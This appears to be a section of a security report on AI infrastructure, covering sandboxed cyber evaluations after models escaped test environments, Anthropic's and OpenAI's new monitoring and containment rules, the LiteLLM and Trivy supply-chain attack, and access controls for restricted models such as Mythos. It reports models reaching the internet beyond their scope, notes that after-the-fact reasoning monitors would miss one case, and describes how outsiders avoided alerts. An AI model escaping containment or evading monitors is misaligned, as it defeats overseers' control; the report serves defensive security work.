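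Irregular says it has no evidence that anyone breached a client's systems or leaked a client's data. But an attacker who took over such an evaluator's accounts might get notes about several developers, and could perhaps also use their unreleased models, often with reduced safeguards, until the developers revoked the keys.

There are too few evaluators for developers to spread their work over many, so they have to reduce the shared risk in other ways. Each developer should give the evaluator its own keys and expect a separate environment, so that one client's test can't affect another's. Each should also run its own check of the network before a test starts. The contract should require the evaluator to warn every client promptly about a fault that might affect them, without revealing which client found it. For the riskiest tests, a second evaluator with independently built infrastructure is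 worth the expense, because two tests in the same faulty environment aren't really independent.

In a letter on the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal standards for testing, containment and disclosure. A common standard would help most by settling who must verify that the environment is sealed, which is what went wrong in this incident. But if everyone copied one flawed configuration, they would all share its weakness, so a standard should specify the test an environment must pass and leave its design open.

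### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed in August

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and allowed them to resume only under new rules. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out these rules, which apply to partners that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The company acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

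By default, such a test must now run without internet access in a hardened sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment. The sandbox's only outside connection is to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. The partner must verify this setup before every evaluation. Before a run, the partner should also have the model try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This should happen under close human supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox.

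In response to the incidents, partners should also confirm that the task can be solved, because a model that can't reach its target often looks for another way. They should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and avoid claims about the environment. The models at Irregular had been told, falsely, that they had no internet access, which gave them reason to doubt that the systems they found were real.

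A monitor also has to follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test, and end the run if the model exceeds its scope. Anthropic built a classifier for its own evaluations that blocks an attempted escape before the action takes place. When Anthropic later tried its monitors on the incidents, the live monitors reliably caught this behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated.

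That failure is a good reason to monitor the network separately. In a cybersecurity test, nearly everything the model does looks like an attack, and Irregular says most monitoring tools flag permitted actions too. But in a sealed environment, a single connection to an unknown outside address is a clear warning sign, whatever explanation the model gives.

OpenAI's changes mainly concern its own research systems, where the Hugging Face attack began. OpenAI paused some work immediately after the attack and resumed it in stages. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes stronger sandboxes for code written by models, and network controls designed so that breaking into one program or supporting service doesn't by itself give access to the internet. OpenAI also removed potentially vulnerable shared services, reduced standing access and began investing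 in using its models to test the boundaries continuously.

OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity appearing. In the most serious cases, if staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. An hour is quick for a security team, but a model can do a lot of damage in that time, so Anthropic's approach of blocking the action first is safer where a false alarm causes little disruption.

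OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A small evaluator whose test uses $100,000 of computing would need about $20,000 more, which the developer should expect to cover. On 4 August, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope, internet access, credentials and stopping conditions for outside tests. Anthropic had concrete rules for its partners by the end of August.

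In October, three US agencies published voluntary practices for developers. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies recommend single-use infrastructure and network connections only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway. They also tell developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. Single-use infrastructure prevents a model from leaving something behind for the next run. But each rebuild could leave a connection open, so the script that builds the environment should try to reach the internet from every machine and refuse to start the test if any attempt succeeds.

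## Choosing and maintaining gateways that hold many keys

Unlike a sealed test environment, an AI gateway needs internet access because it passes requests to outside providers. It also holds the keys those providers accept. Its operator has to decide where to run it, how to supply its keys and how to deliver new code to it. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 are a fair test of each choice.

### What happens to a request

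When an employee's application asks a model a question through a gateway, the request goes through five steps:

1. The application sends the gateway its prompt, the name of the model it wants and its virtual key.
2. The gateway looks up the virtual key in its database to find the team, the models that team may use and the budget it has left. If anything doesn't fit, the gateway rejects the request.
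3. The gateway rewrites the request in the provider's format and replaces the virtual key with the provider's real one.
4. It sends the request on. If the provider is down or overloaded, the gateway can try another.
5. When the answer arrives, the gateway counts the tokens, works out the price and charges it to the team. It logs the request and returns the answer.

Most of the risk comes from the third step, because the gateway needs both the prompt and the real key in readable form to rewrite a request and sign it. Spending controls also belong in the gateway because only it receives every team's requests to every provider.

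Without a gateway, each team would hold real provider keys, and a departing employee could take one. A gateway instead gives teams virtual keys, which work only at the gateway and which an administrator can cancel in seconds. This makes small leaks less harmful, but a large one is much worse because the gateway holds many provider keys. Trend Micro describes such tools as "high-value collateral" in attacks on the software they depend on, which fits what happened to LiteLLM.

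### From Trivy to LiteLLM

In March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces them to Trivy, an open-source scanner that LiteLLM used to check its software for known flaws. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, had already suffered a break-in.

In late February, an intruder exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated build system on GitHub and stole a privileged access token. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) identifies the intruder as an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw, and attributes the later attacks to TeamPCP, a criminal group that used the remaining access. According to Aqua Security (2026), the Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. The vulnerability record reproduced in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* adds that the replacement took a few days and that the old credentials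 didn't all stop working at once. An intruder with a token that still worked could have copied the new credentials.

On 19 March, TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy. It also replaced 76 of the 77 version tags on the component that runs Trivy inside other projects' builds. A tag is a label that points to a version of the code, and whoever controls the project can point it to a different version. Builds that used a tag to fetch an old, trusted version therefore received the malicious code. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) puts the exposure at about three hours for Trivy itself and 12 hours for the tags.

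LiteLLM's build system automatically installed the malicious version of the Trivy scanner. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, blame three weaknesses in *Security Townhall Updates*. The company hadn't specified which version of Trivy to use. All build steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps. Those secrets included permanent credentials for publishing new releases.

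The attackers used the credentials to upload malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python developers install packages. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, with malware that ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later and added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the malware ran on any machine that had the package, even if nobody there used LiteLLM.

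It collected cloud credentials, database passwords, the keys that administrators use to log in to servers, and environment variables, the settings where many programs keep their AI providers' keys. It encrypted this data and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. On systems that use Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of machines, it tried to read every secret in the group and install a backdoor on each machine.

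FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how a bug exposed the malware in this package at the company, which makes AI research agents. The malware's startup file launched another copy of Python, which ran the file again, and so on until the machine crashed. The package had been installed as a dependency of a code editor plugin. FutureSearch alerted PyPI and LiteLLM's maintainers, but somebody closed the public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion, so anyone who relied on that page for security news would have had trouble finding the warning.

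The malware mainly threatened developers' computers, build systems and gateways that companies had assembled themselves. It did not affect LiteLLM's hosted customers or companies that ran the gateway from its official Docker image, a ready-made package with fixed versions of all its components.

### How many people installed it

CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations* reports that LiteLLM is downloaded more than 97 million times a month. That averages about 2,200 downloads a minute, or roughly 90,000 in the 40 minutes for which LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available.

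This estimate assumes that every installation fetches the newest version. Many don't, because developers can pin a package to an exact version, or use a lock file to pin everything an application depends on. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found 46,996 downloads of the two malicious versions in 46 minutes, based on PyPI's download records. At 2,200 a minute, there would have been about 101,000.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a higher count, over 119,000 downloads, and a much longer exposure of 2 hours and 32 minutes. Its timeline also conflicts with FutureSearch's. PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, at about 11:58, but FutureSearch says PyPI blocked both versions at 11:25. PyPI's figures deserve more trust because PyPI did the blocking. The two counts are closer when expressed as rates, about 780 and 1,020 downloads a minute. For anyone checking their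 own systems, the safest window is LiteLLM's, which runs until 16:00 UTC.

Neither count shows how many victims there were, because a build system that starts afresh for every job may download the same package hundreds of times a day, while a single download copied into an image can run on many machines. Nearly a third of the downloads that FutureSearch counted were of version 1.82.7, which did nothing unless a program loaded the gateway component.

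FutureSearch also examined 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM and found that 88% would have accepted a malicious version. Lock files usually protect only the application they belong to, so a library's loose version rules still apply to everyone who installs it. Whoever assembles the final gateway therefore has to pin the versions.

### Mercor and the August data

Arghire (2026) reported in SecurityWeek on 2 April that Mercor, an AI recruiting firm, was investigating a breach linked to LiteLLM. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken 4 TB of Mercor's data, but may have exaggerated the amount. Credentials take up little space, so if the figure is roughly right, the malware probably stole only credentials, and the thieves would have had to log in with them to copy the rest.

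On 12 August, CloudSEK (2026), a security company, announced that it had linked more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 "software pipelines" to the incident. The 434,000 figure is a count of files. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack* (2026) describes CloudSEK's dataset as built from about 434,000 captured files, and another security company, Hudson Rock, found 433,909 files in its copy of the stolen data. One pipeline can leave a new file every time it runs, so the number of pipelines must be lower.

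The organisation counts differ because the analysts didn't count the same thing. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) has Hudson Rock's figures:

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2,188 | Organisation records with enough identifying detail to analyse | SOCRadar |
| 2,488 | Company domains matched to captured files | InfoStealers |
| More than 2,500 | Organisations potentially exposed | CloudSEK |
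| 118,829 | Captured build-system files matched to a domain | InfoStealers |
| 433,909 | All files in the stolen archive | InfoStealers |

CloudSEK told CPO Magazine that its totals describe "reconstructed exposure" and don't prove that every listed organisation was compromised. The number of secrets listed for each organisation is also a poor guide to the damage. SOCRadar found one entry with 3,459 secrets from six files, while Volkswagen's entry lists none from 2,242 pipeline runs.

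Most of the exposure didn't come from LiteLLM. SOCRadar checked the time stamps and found that 2,085 of the 2,188 organisations (95%) were already in the data before 24 March. The earliest record dates from 19 March, within half an hour of the attack on Trivy. Only 103 organisations first appear on the day of the malicious LiteLLM releases. LiteLLM may have affected more than those 103, since some of the earlier organisations may have been hit twice and the data is incomplete. But companies that checked only for LiteLLM in August could have missed the source of their exposure.

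AI keys were a small part of the stolen credentials. SOCRadar found OpenAI keys for 157 organisations, Amazon cloud keys for 321, and login tokens of various kinds for 1,001. Replacing only the AI providers' keys would have left most of the stolen credentials working.

CloudSEK found no sign that criminals were trading the data, but SOCRadar saw a broker offering it on Telegram. SOCRadar also cites two confirmed uses of stolen access. The security firm Sophos linked a ransomware attack to credentials from TeamPCP. The EU's cybersecurity service concluded with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy compromise to enter a European Commission cloud account, from which they took about 92 GB of compressed data.

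### Salesloft Drift

The LiteLLM malware had to run on a victim's machine, but the attackers in the Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025 didn't need to touch their victims' machines. Drift is a chat assistant for company websites, and many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records of their clients. Each connection used a token that let Drift in without a password. Salesloft stored the tokens, and the attackers stole them from Drift's cloud systems.

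Google's threat researchers reported that the thieves copied customers' Salesforce data from 8 to 18 August, potentially affecting more than 700 organisations. Cloudflare, one of them, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen material, which was mostly the kind of information people paste into support requests. It replaced all the tokens and saw no sign of misuse.

Pinning would not have helped Drift's customers, because they had installed nothing malicious. They could have given Drift permission to read fewer records, or accepted its tokens only from Drift's own network addresses. Clients of a hosted AI gateway are in much the same position, except that a thief who broke into the gateway would find the keys to their AI providers.

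### Self-hosted or hosted

Running the gateway on a company's own servers would have limited a theft like the one at Drift, because the attackers would have had to break into each company separately. Using a hosted gateway would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM releases, but so would running the official image on a company's own servers.

The main drawback of self-hosting is maintenance. SOCRadar mentions an unrelated flaw, reported in June 2026, that let attackers skip LiteLLM's login and run commands. A self-hosted gateway stays vulnerable to such an attack until its owner installs the fix, whereas a vendor can update every client at once. A company that has nobody to install an urgent fix over a weekend is probably better off with a hosted gateway.

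The vendor of a hosted gateway can read its clients' prompts, and one break-in can reach every client, as with the shared consoles discussed earlier. Clients should create separate provider keys for the vendor, each with a spending limit set at the provider. They can then cancel the keys themselves, even if the vendor is slow to admit a breach.

### One gateway or several

A company could also run separate gateways for, say, customer-facing products and internal experiments. A thief who took over the experimental gateway would not get the customer-facing gateway's keys or prompts. Similar separation in LiteLLM's release process would have limited the compromise at its source. Dholakia and Jaff now plan to run tests, security scans and publishing in isolated environments, so that a malicious scanner can't read the publishing credentials.

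Using several gateways doesn't help much if the same attack can reach all of them. The LiteLLM malware tried to read every secret in a Kubernetes cluster, so two gateways in the same cluster could both have lost their secrets. Five gateways that all install the newest version overnight could all have installed the malicious one. If the company updates them a day apart, a malicious release that PyPI removes within three hours can reach at most one.

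Running several gateways takes more administration. Each one needs its own updates, administrators, provider keys and budgets, and somebody has to add up the spending across them. Two gateways are usually enough for a small company, with the more valuable keys in the one that changes less often.

### Keys stored inside or issued from a vault

A vault is a separate system that stores secrets and gives them to programs that can prove their identity. At best, it issues the gateway a temporary credential that expires within an hour or so. The large cloud companies support this for the AI models they host. If an AI provider accepts only a fixed key, the vault has to give the gateway that key, and an attacker who breaks into the gateway can still copy it from memory.

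Temporary credentials would have done most to limit the damage after the thefts. The LiteLLM malware collected secrets in March, and the data was still worth analysing, and apparently selling, in August. Credentials that expired after an hour would have been useless by the next morning. Drift's stolen tokens worked for at least ten days. Short-lived publishing credentials might also have prevented the malicious LiteLLM releases, because the attackers uploaded the first of them about 33 hours after the last known malicious version of Trivy had disappeared.

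LiteLLM has since begun to adopt PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces permanent publishing tokens with short-lived ones tied to a project's approved build process. An attacker who controls that process can still get a valid token, and TeamPCP had used Trivy's own release process to build its malicious version of Trivy. FutureSearch's claim that Trusted Publishers would have prevented the attack is therefore slightly overstated.

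A vault adds another system that can fail and stop all AI requests. It is also a target, and SOCRadar lists vault tokens among the secrets at risk in the LiteLLM attack. An intruder who holds the gateway's identity can keep requesting new credentials from the vault until someone revokes that identity. After a break-in, the administrator has to revoke it first and then issue new keys only to a clean machine. Aqua Security replaced its credentials piecemeal, which left access open while the new ones were in use.

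### Automatic or delayed updates

Automatic updates can install malware as quickly as fixes. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any package published in the last few days, and uses three days as its example. The malicious LiteLLM releases were available for less than three hours by PyPI's count. Those of Telnyx, another package the same group attacked, were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes, so a one-day cooldown would have kept both out.

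But a delay works only if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime. The LiteLLM malware crashed machines by mistake, and a better-written version might have gone unnoticed for longer than three days. Outside researchers also scan new PyPI packages, so the protection doesn't depend entirely on attackers' mistakes.

Delaying updates leaves known flaws open for longer. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, two popular update tools, skip the cooldown for security fixes by default. The same rule makes sense for a gateway, with a person approving each exception, because three days is too long to leave a flaw like the one reported in June, which let attackers bypass the login.

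A cooldown also needs pinning. The attackers who compromised Trivy changed the code behind old version tags, and a rule that checks only a version's number or age could have accepted the changed code. Pinning to a hash, a fingerprint calculated from the code, is safer because any change to the code produces a different hash. PyPI warns that a plain list of package versions lacks these hashes. Administrators can also check the signatures on official LiteLLM images, which LiteLLM has signed since version 1.83.0. Someone who stole only the image registry password could upload a fake image but couldn't sign it.

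Ordinary bugs are another reason to test an update before it reaches the main gateway. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM made us accidentally make our product free for a week* describes a routine update in June 2026 that stopped the company from charging its customers for six and a half days. The company had alerts for runaway spending but none for spending that dropped to zero. Briefly running the update on a second gateway, using a provider key with a low spending limit, would show whether the gateway's record of costs still matches the provider's bill.

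## Granting, approving and ending access

Short-lived credentials help secure access by people as well as gateways, but someone also has to check each person's identity, decide what access they need and notice when they have finished. There was no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to frontier models when Hurel and colleagues published their study in May 2026, so each developer or console operator has to write its own procedure.

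### One account from request to closure

Suppose two hospitals share a monitoring console, and some traces from their appointment assistants are missing. The assistants' supplier wants to send an engineer to investigate. A usable request names the engineer, the two assistants, the dates of the missing traces and the day the work should end. A request for "console access for support" is too vague to approve.

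The console's operator must first confirm the engineer's identity and that the supplier sent them. An email from the supplier's address proves neither, because an intruder could have taken over the mailbox. Calling the supplier on a number from the contract and then checking the engineer's identity document makes impersonation harder. Hurel and colleagues also recommend screening the people involved and assessing the evaluator's own security before granting access to unreleased models.

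Next, the account needs a named owner among the operator's staff. The owner knows why the account exists, receives the warnings before it expires and answers for it if something goes wrong. When owners change jobs, they hand the account to someone else or close it. A shared mailbox is a poor substitute for a named owner because everyone who reads it can assume a colleague has dealt with the warning.

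The engineer gets separate credentials for each hospital. A thief who steals one set can't use it to read the other hospital's records, and either hospital can end the engineer's access without waiting for the other. If both sets are active on the same infected laptop, however, an attacker could reach both hospitals' records, so the operator should activate the second set only after the engineer has finished with the first hospital.

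To log in, the engineer uses a hardware key, a small device containing a secret that never leaves it. The console sends a random number, and the device signs it together with the web address the browser is visiting. A fake login page has a different address, so any signature it collects is useless at the real console. But the device protects only the login. Afterwards the browser holds a session token, which a thief could copy and use until it expires. Programs that log in with a fixed key don't use the device at all. The operator has to repeat the identity check before replacing a lost device, or an intruder could phone and ask for a new one.

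The permission should cover only reading the traces in the request. Before handing over the account, the owner can log in and check that it cannot open another week's records or change a setting.

The account expires on the date given in the request, and any extension needs a new request. Hurel and colleagues assign automatic expiry to the developer alone and the termination checklist to the developer and evaluator jointly. This split is sensible because an expiry date works even if the outside firm forgets to report that the job is done. The firm must still give prompt notice when an employee leaves before that date, since the operator's personnel system has no record of the firm's employees.

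Access can continue after the login is disabled, because the engineer may have created a key for a script, scheduled a daily export or left a session open. The owner should look for all of these, then try the old credentials and keep a record of the refusal as proof. The supplier should also confirm in writing that it has deleted its copies of the records, though the operator usually can't verify the deletion.

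### Standing access and just-in-time access

Even a well-run account may be open for much longer than anyone uses it. Thirty accounts with standing access are open for 30 × 8,760 = 262,800 account-hours a year. If each holder needs access for six hours a week, together they use 30 × 6 × 52 = 9,360 of those hours, or 3.6%.

With just-in-time access, the engineer has a login that gives no access by itself. For each task, they state what they need and for how long. If an approver agrees, the console adds the permission and removes it when the time is up. Someone who steals the login at a random moment then has a 3.6% chance of finding a permission active.

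In practice, the figure will be higher because people ask for more time than they need. If the six hours of work fall on two days and the console grants eight hours each day, the accounts are open for 24,960 hours a year, or 9.5% of the total. An intruder who has infected the engineer's laptop can also wait for the next approved session. Just-in-time access therefore protects best against the misuse of old, leaked or forgotten credentials, and much less against someone watching the engineer work.

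Requiring approval for access doesn't help if the console approves every request automatically, since someone with stolen credentials can make requests too. For low-risk read access, an automatic check that the request matches an open support case may be enough. Anything more sensitive needs approval from a person who can recognise when a request makes no sense.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

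Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and documents it had seen. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration.

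One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and so had permission to use some of them. According to the longer extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the group guessed Mythos's online location from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. They knew that format from the data breach at Mercor, the recruiting firm that the LiteLLM attack had exposed. The source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. To avoid attention, the group reportedly built simple websites instead of using hacking prompts, so alerts for dangerous requests would probably have missed them.

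Anthropic told reporters only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems.

The group's access appears to have ended between 23 and 28 April. On 23 April, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that the group still had access, but he was citing Bloomberg's report and had no reply from Anthropic. By 28 April, Anthropic had reported revoking the access, according to CAL-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre. Counting from the announcement date, this suggests that the access lasted between two and three weeks. The bulletin isn't a perfect source, since it dates the model's release to 14 April, a week later than the date given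 in The Standard's *Anthropics Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users* and other press reports.

If these reports are accurate, the most useful control would have been a list of permitted models for each account. The contractor's login would then not have opened Mythos, even with the right address. Underhill (2026), in *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, quotes a security executive who said the group had reportedly got in "by just changing a model name", which a missing permission check would explain. Underhill also recommends addresses that outsiders can't predict. These would have slowed the group down, but an address can leak, as the Mercor data showed.

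The value of other controls depends on facts that aren't public:

- A hardware key would have made it harder for the contractor's employee to share a login with people elsewhere. It would not have helped if the employee logged in and then let the others use the session.
- Just-in-time access would have kept the group out if the employee had no approved task that day. The published accounts don't establish whether the evaluation work was still going on.
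- An extra approver would have helped only if somebody had to approve access to each new model. Nobody in the group seems to have needed to ask.

It also isn't clear whether the missing check was Anthropic's or the vendor's. Bloomberg withheld the contractor's name for security reasons. The number of people is uncertain too, because it is three in the Californian bulletin and a handful in Bloomberg's report.

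A leak also becomes more likely as more people have access, as with the copies of model weights discussed earlier. About 40 organisations besides the launch partners had the preview at the time, and David Lindner of Contrast Security told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people in the participating companies probably had access. If 2,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is about 86%. Background checks can lower each person's chance, but it may be easier to cut the number of people who have access at any one time.

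### How many people should approve

Approval protects a console only while the approvers' own accounts are safe. Suppose a firm has three approvers, and each has a 2% chance of being compromised. If any one of them can approve a request, an intruder needs only one of the three accounts. Requiring two approvals makes a false approval far less likely, at the cost of sometimes having to wait. The last column assumes that each approver is available 90% of the time:

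| Approvals required | Chance that an intruder controls enough approvers | Chance that enough approvers are available |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 5.9% | 99.9% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.0008% | 72.9% |

The 0.12% figure is the chance that exactly two of the three approvers are compromised (3 × 0.02² × 0.98) plus the chance that all three are (0.02³). Requiring two approvals is usually best, because requiring a third reduces a risk that is already small and leaves the firm unable to approve access more than a quarter of the time.

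These figures hold only if the compromises are independent, which they often aren't. The three approvers may use the same login service, or one administrator may be able to reset all their passwords. If there is a 1% chance that a single event compromises all three, the chance of a false approval under the two-person rule rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Choosing approvers from different organisations reduces this risk. For the engineer's request, one could work for the console's operator and another for the hospital whose records are involved.

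The two-approval rule also has to cover changes to the rule itself, including adding approvers. Otherwise, an administrator who can appoint approvers could add two accounts of their own and approve anything. Each approval should apply to one exact request, including the tenant, the permission and the length of time, so that an intruder cannot get approval for something harmless and then enlarge the request.

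Approvers also stop reading requests carefully when they get too many. If the 30 account holders each ask for three two-hour sessions a week, that makes 90 requests, or 18 every working day. Requiring two approvals for each would mean 36 decisions a day, and the second approver would soon approve requests just because the first had. It is better to reserve the two-person rule for access that could do serious damage.

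### Different rules for reading, changing and stopping

Reading, changing and stopping need different rules because they go wrong in different ways. Nobody can recall records that an intruder has copied, so approval has to come first. A change can usually wait an hour for a second opinion, and it can do lasting harm if it creates a hidden account or weakens a safety filter. An emergency stop may be useless after an hour. These rules would suit a console with many tenants:

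| Power | Approval | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Read one tenant's records | One person at that tenant | At the end of the session |
| Export records in bulk | Two people, one of them at the tenant | After one export |
| Change settings or permissions | Two people who have seen the exact change | Once the change is made and checked |
| Stop one tenant's system | None in advance; the tenant hears at once | When the tenant approves a restart |
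| Stop many tenants' systems | Two people on call | When each tenant approves its own restart |

Permission to stop a system shouldn't automatically include permission to restart it. An intruder with both could restart a dangerous agent as soon as staff halted it. Tenants also need a way to approve restarts outside the console, such as a phone call to a known number, in case an intruder controls the console.

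Requiring two people for a wide stop would be dangerous if they were hard to reach. With an on-call rota, each of the three might be available 99% of the time, so the firm could reach at least two of them 99.97% of the time. While waiting for the second person, a single operator could still stop tenants one at a time, as long as the console limits the rate. If the limit were one tenant every five minutes, the operator could halt the worst-affected systems first, but a lone intruder would need almost 17 hours to stop all 200 tenants in the earlier example.

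An operator also needs to be able to end access for only the intended users. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off every customer to make sure it complied. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours*, the company had 90 minutes to act and no way to check nationality at scale. The government said it issued the order because there was a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic considered the bypass too narrow to justify the order.

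Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that some early testers, including Cisco, kept access to the older preview version after the order, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access.

A government order caused this outage, but an intruder with the same command could have caused the same one. The case also shows that an operator can cut off a particular group only if it already knows who belongs to it. If the console records each account's employer, tenant and task, the operator can cut off one supplier's staff within minutes. Without those records, it may have to cut off every user or leave them all connected.

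### The dispute over disabling AI chips

The broadest stop command under discussion would disable the chips that AI systems run on. The US restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but smugglers evade the rules, and some politicians and researchers want a way to disable diverted chips remotely. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, objected in an August 2025 blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber. He argued that a built-in kill switch would create a single point of failure and that hackers and hostile governments would exploit it. He rejected the comparison with remotely wiping a phone because the phone's owner chooses and controls that feature. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, since the Chinese authorities had just questioned it about possible backdoors in its chips.

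Reber's security argument is close to the one Abelson and colleagues made against police access to encrypted messages. The potential damage is greater than with a console for 200 tenants, because a single command might stop data centres in many countries.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is the bill that has come furthest in Congress, and it would require a way to verify where advanced chips are. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, lists three ways to do this: inspections, sworn statements from companies, and signals that a chip sends when it connects, which are the hardest to evade. The authorities could learn that a chip had moved, but the bill wouldn't create a command to switch it off.

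Most of the public argument has been about whether tracking would work. The bill's authors said from the start that the technology existed. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, answered in November that Nvidia representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

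Foster's account is plausible because Nvidia already sells tracking software. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers use to monitor their own chips, and confirmed that the tool can identify the country a chip is in. About a year later, Nvidia said it would require certain cloud providers outside the US to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

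None of this answers Reber's objection, because a company that can track its chips may still be right that a kill switch is dangerous. The better reply is that the bill lets the authorities see where chips are but not shut them down. That access needs protection too, since a list of where the world's most advanced chips are would interest thieves and foreign militaries.

In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act with minimal changes, as had the last committee chairman whose consent was needed. Congress still had to pass that act, which it has done every year for half a century.

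Remote stopping may return to the debate in 2027, when Foster plans to propose a stricter bill. Each advanced chip would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. A chip without a valid licence wouldn't work, so nobody would have to send a stop command. But whoever controlled the licences could stop chips by refusing to renew them, and an attacker could stop them by taking the licensing service offline.

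The length of the licence would determine much of the risk. If chips had to renew it every day, a smuggled chip would soon stop working, but an outage of more than a day would also shut down every legitimate data centre. A 30-day licence would allow time for repairs but give a smuggler up to 30 days of use. Reber's objection would apply fully to a single service that licensed every chip. Several independent services, each covering part of the supply and requiring two people to refuse a renewal, would reduce the damage from a break-in, but there would be more systems to defend.

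### Emergency access and its review

All the procedures so far assume that the login service works and that approvers can be reached. Under the two-person rule, too few approvers are available 2.8% of the time. A firm with ten requests a week that need two approvers would have this problem about 15 times a year. Most of those requests can wait until a second approver is available, but if the firm has no procedure for the rest, its staff will unofficially keep a spare administrator's password.

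A better solution is an emergency account that is set up in advance and that nobody uses for ordinary work. It shouldn't depend on the normal login service, which may be what has failed. The firm can protect the account with two hardware keys, either of which unlocks it, and keep them in sealed envelopes in different buildings. Using either key alerts all the approvers and the affected tenants, so an intruder can't use the account unnoticed. The permission should end after a few hours, even if the emergency continues.

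An emergency account should have only the powers that an emergency requires. These nearly always include stopping a system and cancelling credentials. They may include reading records if staff have to find out what an agent is doing. They almost never include exporting a whole archive or appointing a permanent administrator, and leaving those powers out makes the account's credentials much less valuable to a thief.

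Someone who didn't use the account should review how it was used, ideally by the next working day. The reviewer compares the console's log with the user's explanation and decides whether the normal route would have been fast enough. They also check that the user has undone every temporary change, especially any new account or key. The firm then replaces the old credential, which is no longer secret, and seals the new one in a new envelope.

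The review shouldn't punish people for a false alarm made in good faith, or the next operator will hesitate while an agent does damage. But frequent use is a warning sign. If staff open the envelope every month because approvers don't answer at night, the firm needs a better rota. It should also rehearse the procedure at least once a year on a harmless test system, because a hardware key can stop working in its envelope without anyone noticing.

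## Deciding where monitoring records are kept

Reviewers can check an emergency login using one short log of the administrator's actions, but they need far more data to find misuse of the AI systems themselves, because the evidence may be spread over thousands of conversations. Storing those conversations for many organisations in one place reduces the organisations' privacy and creates an obvious target for thieves.

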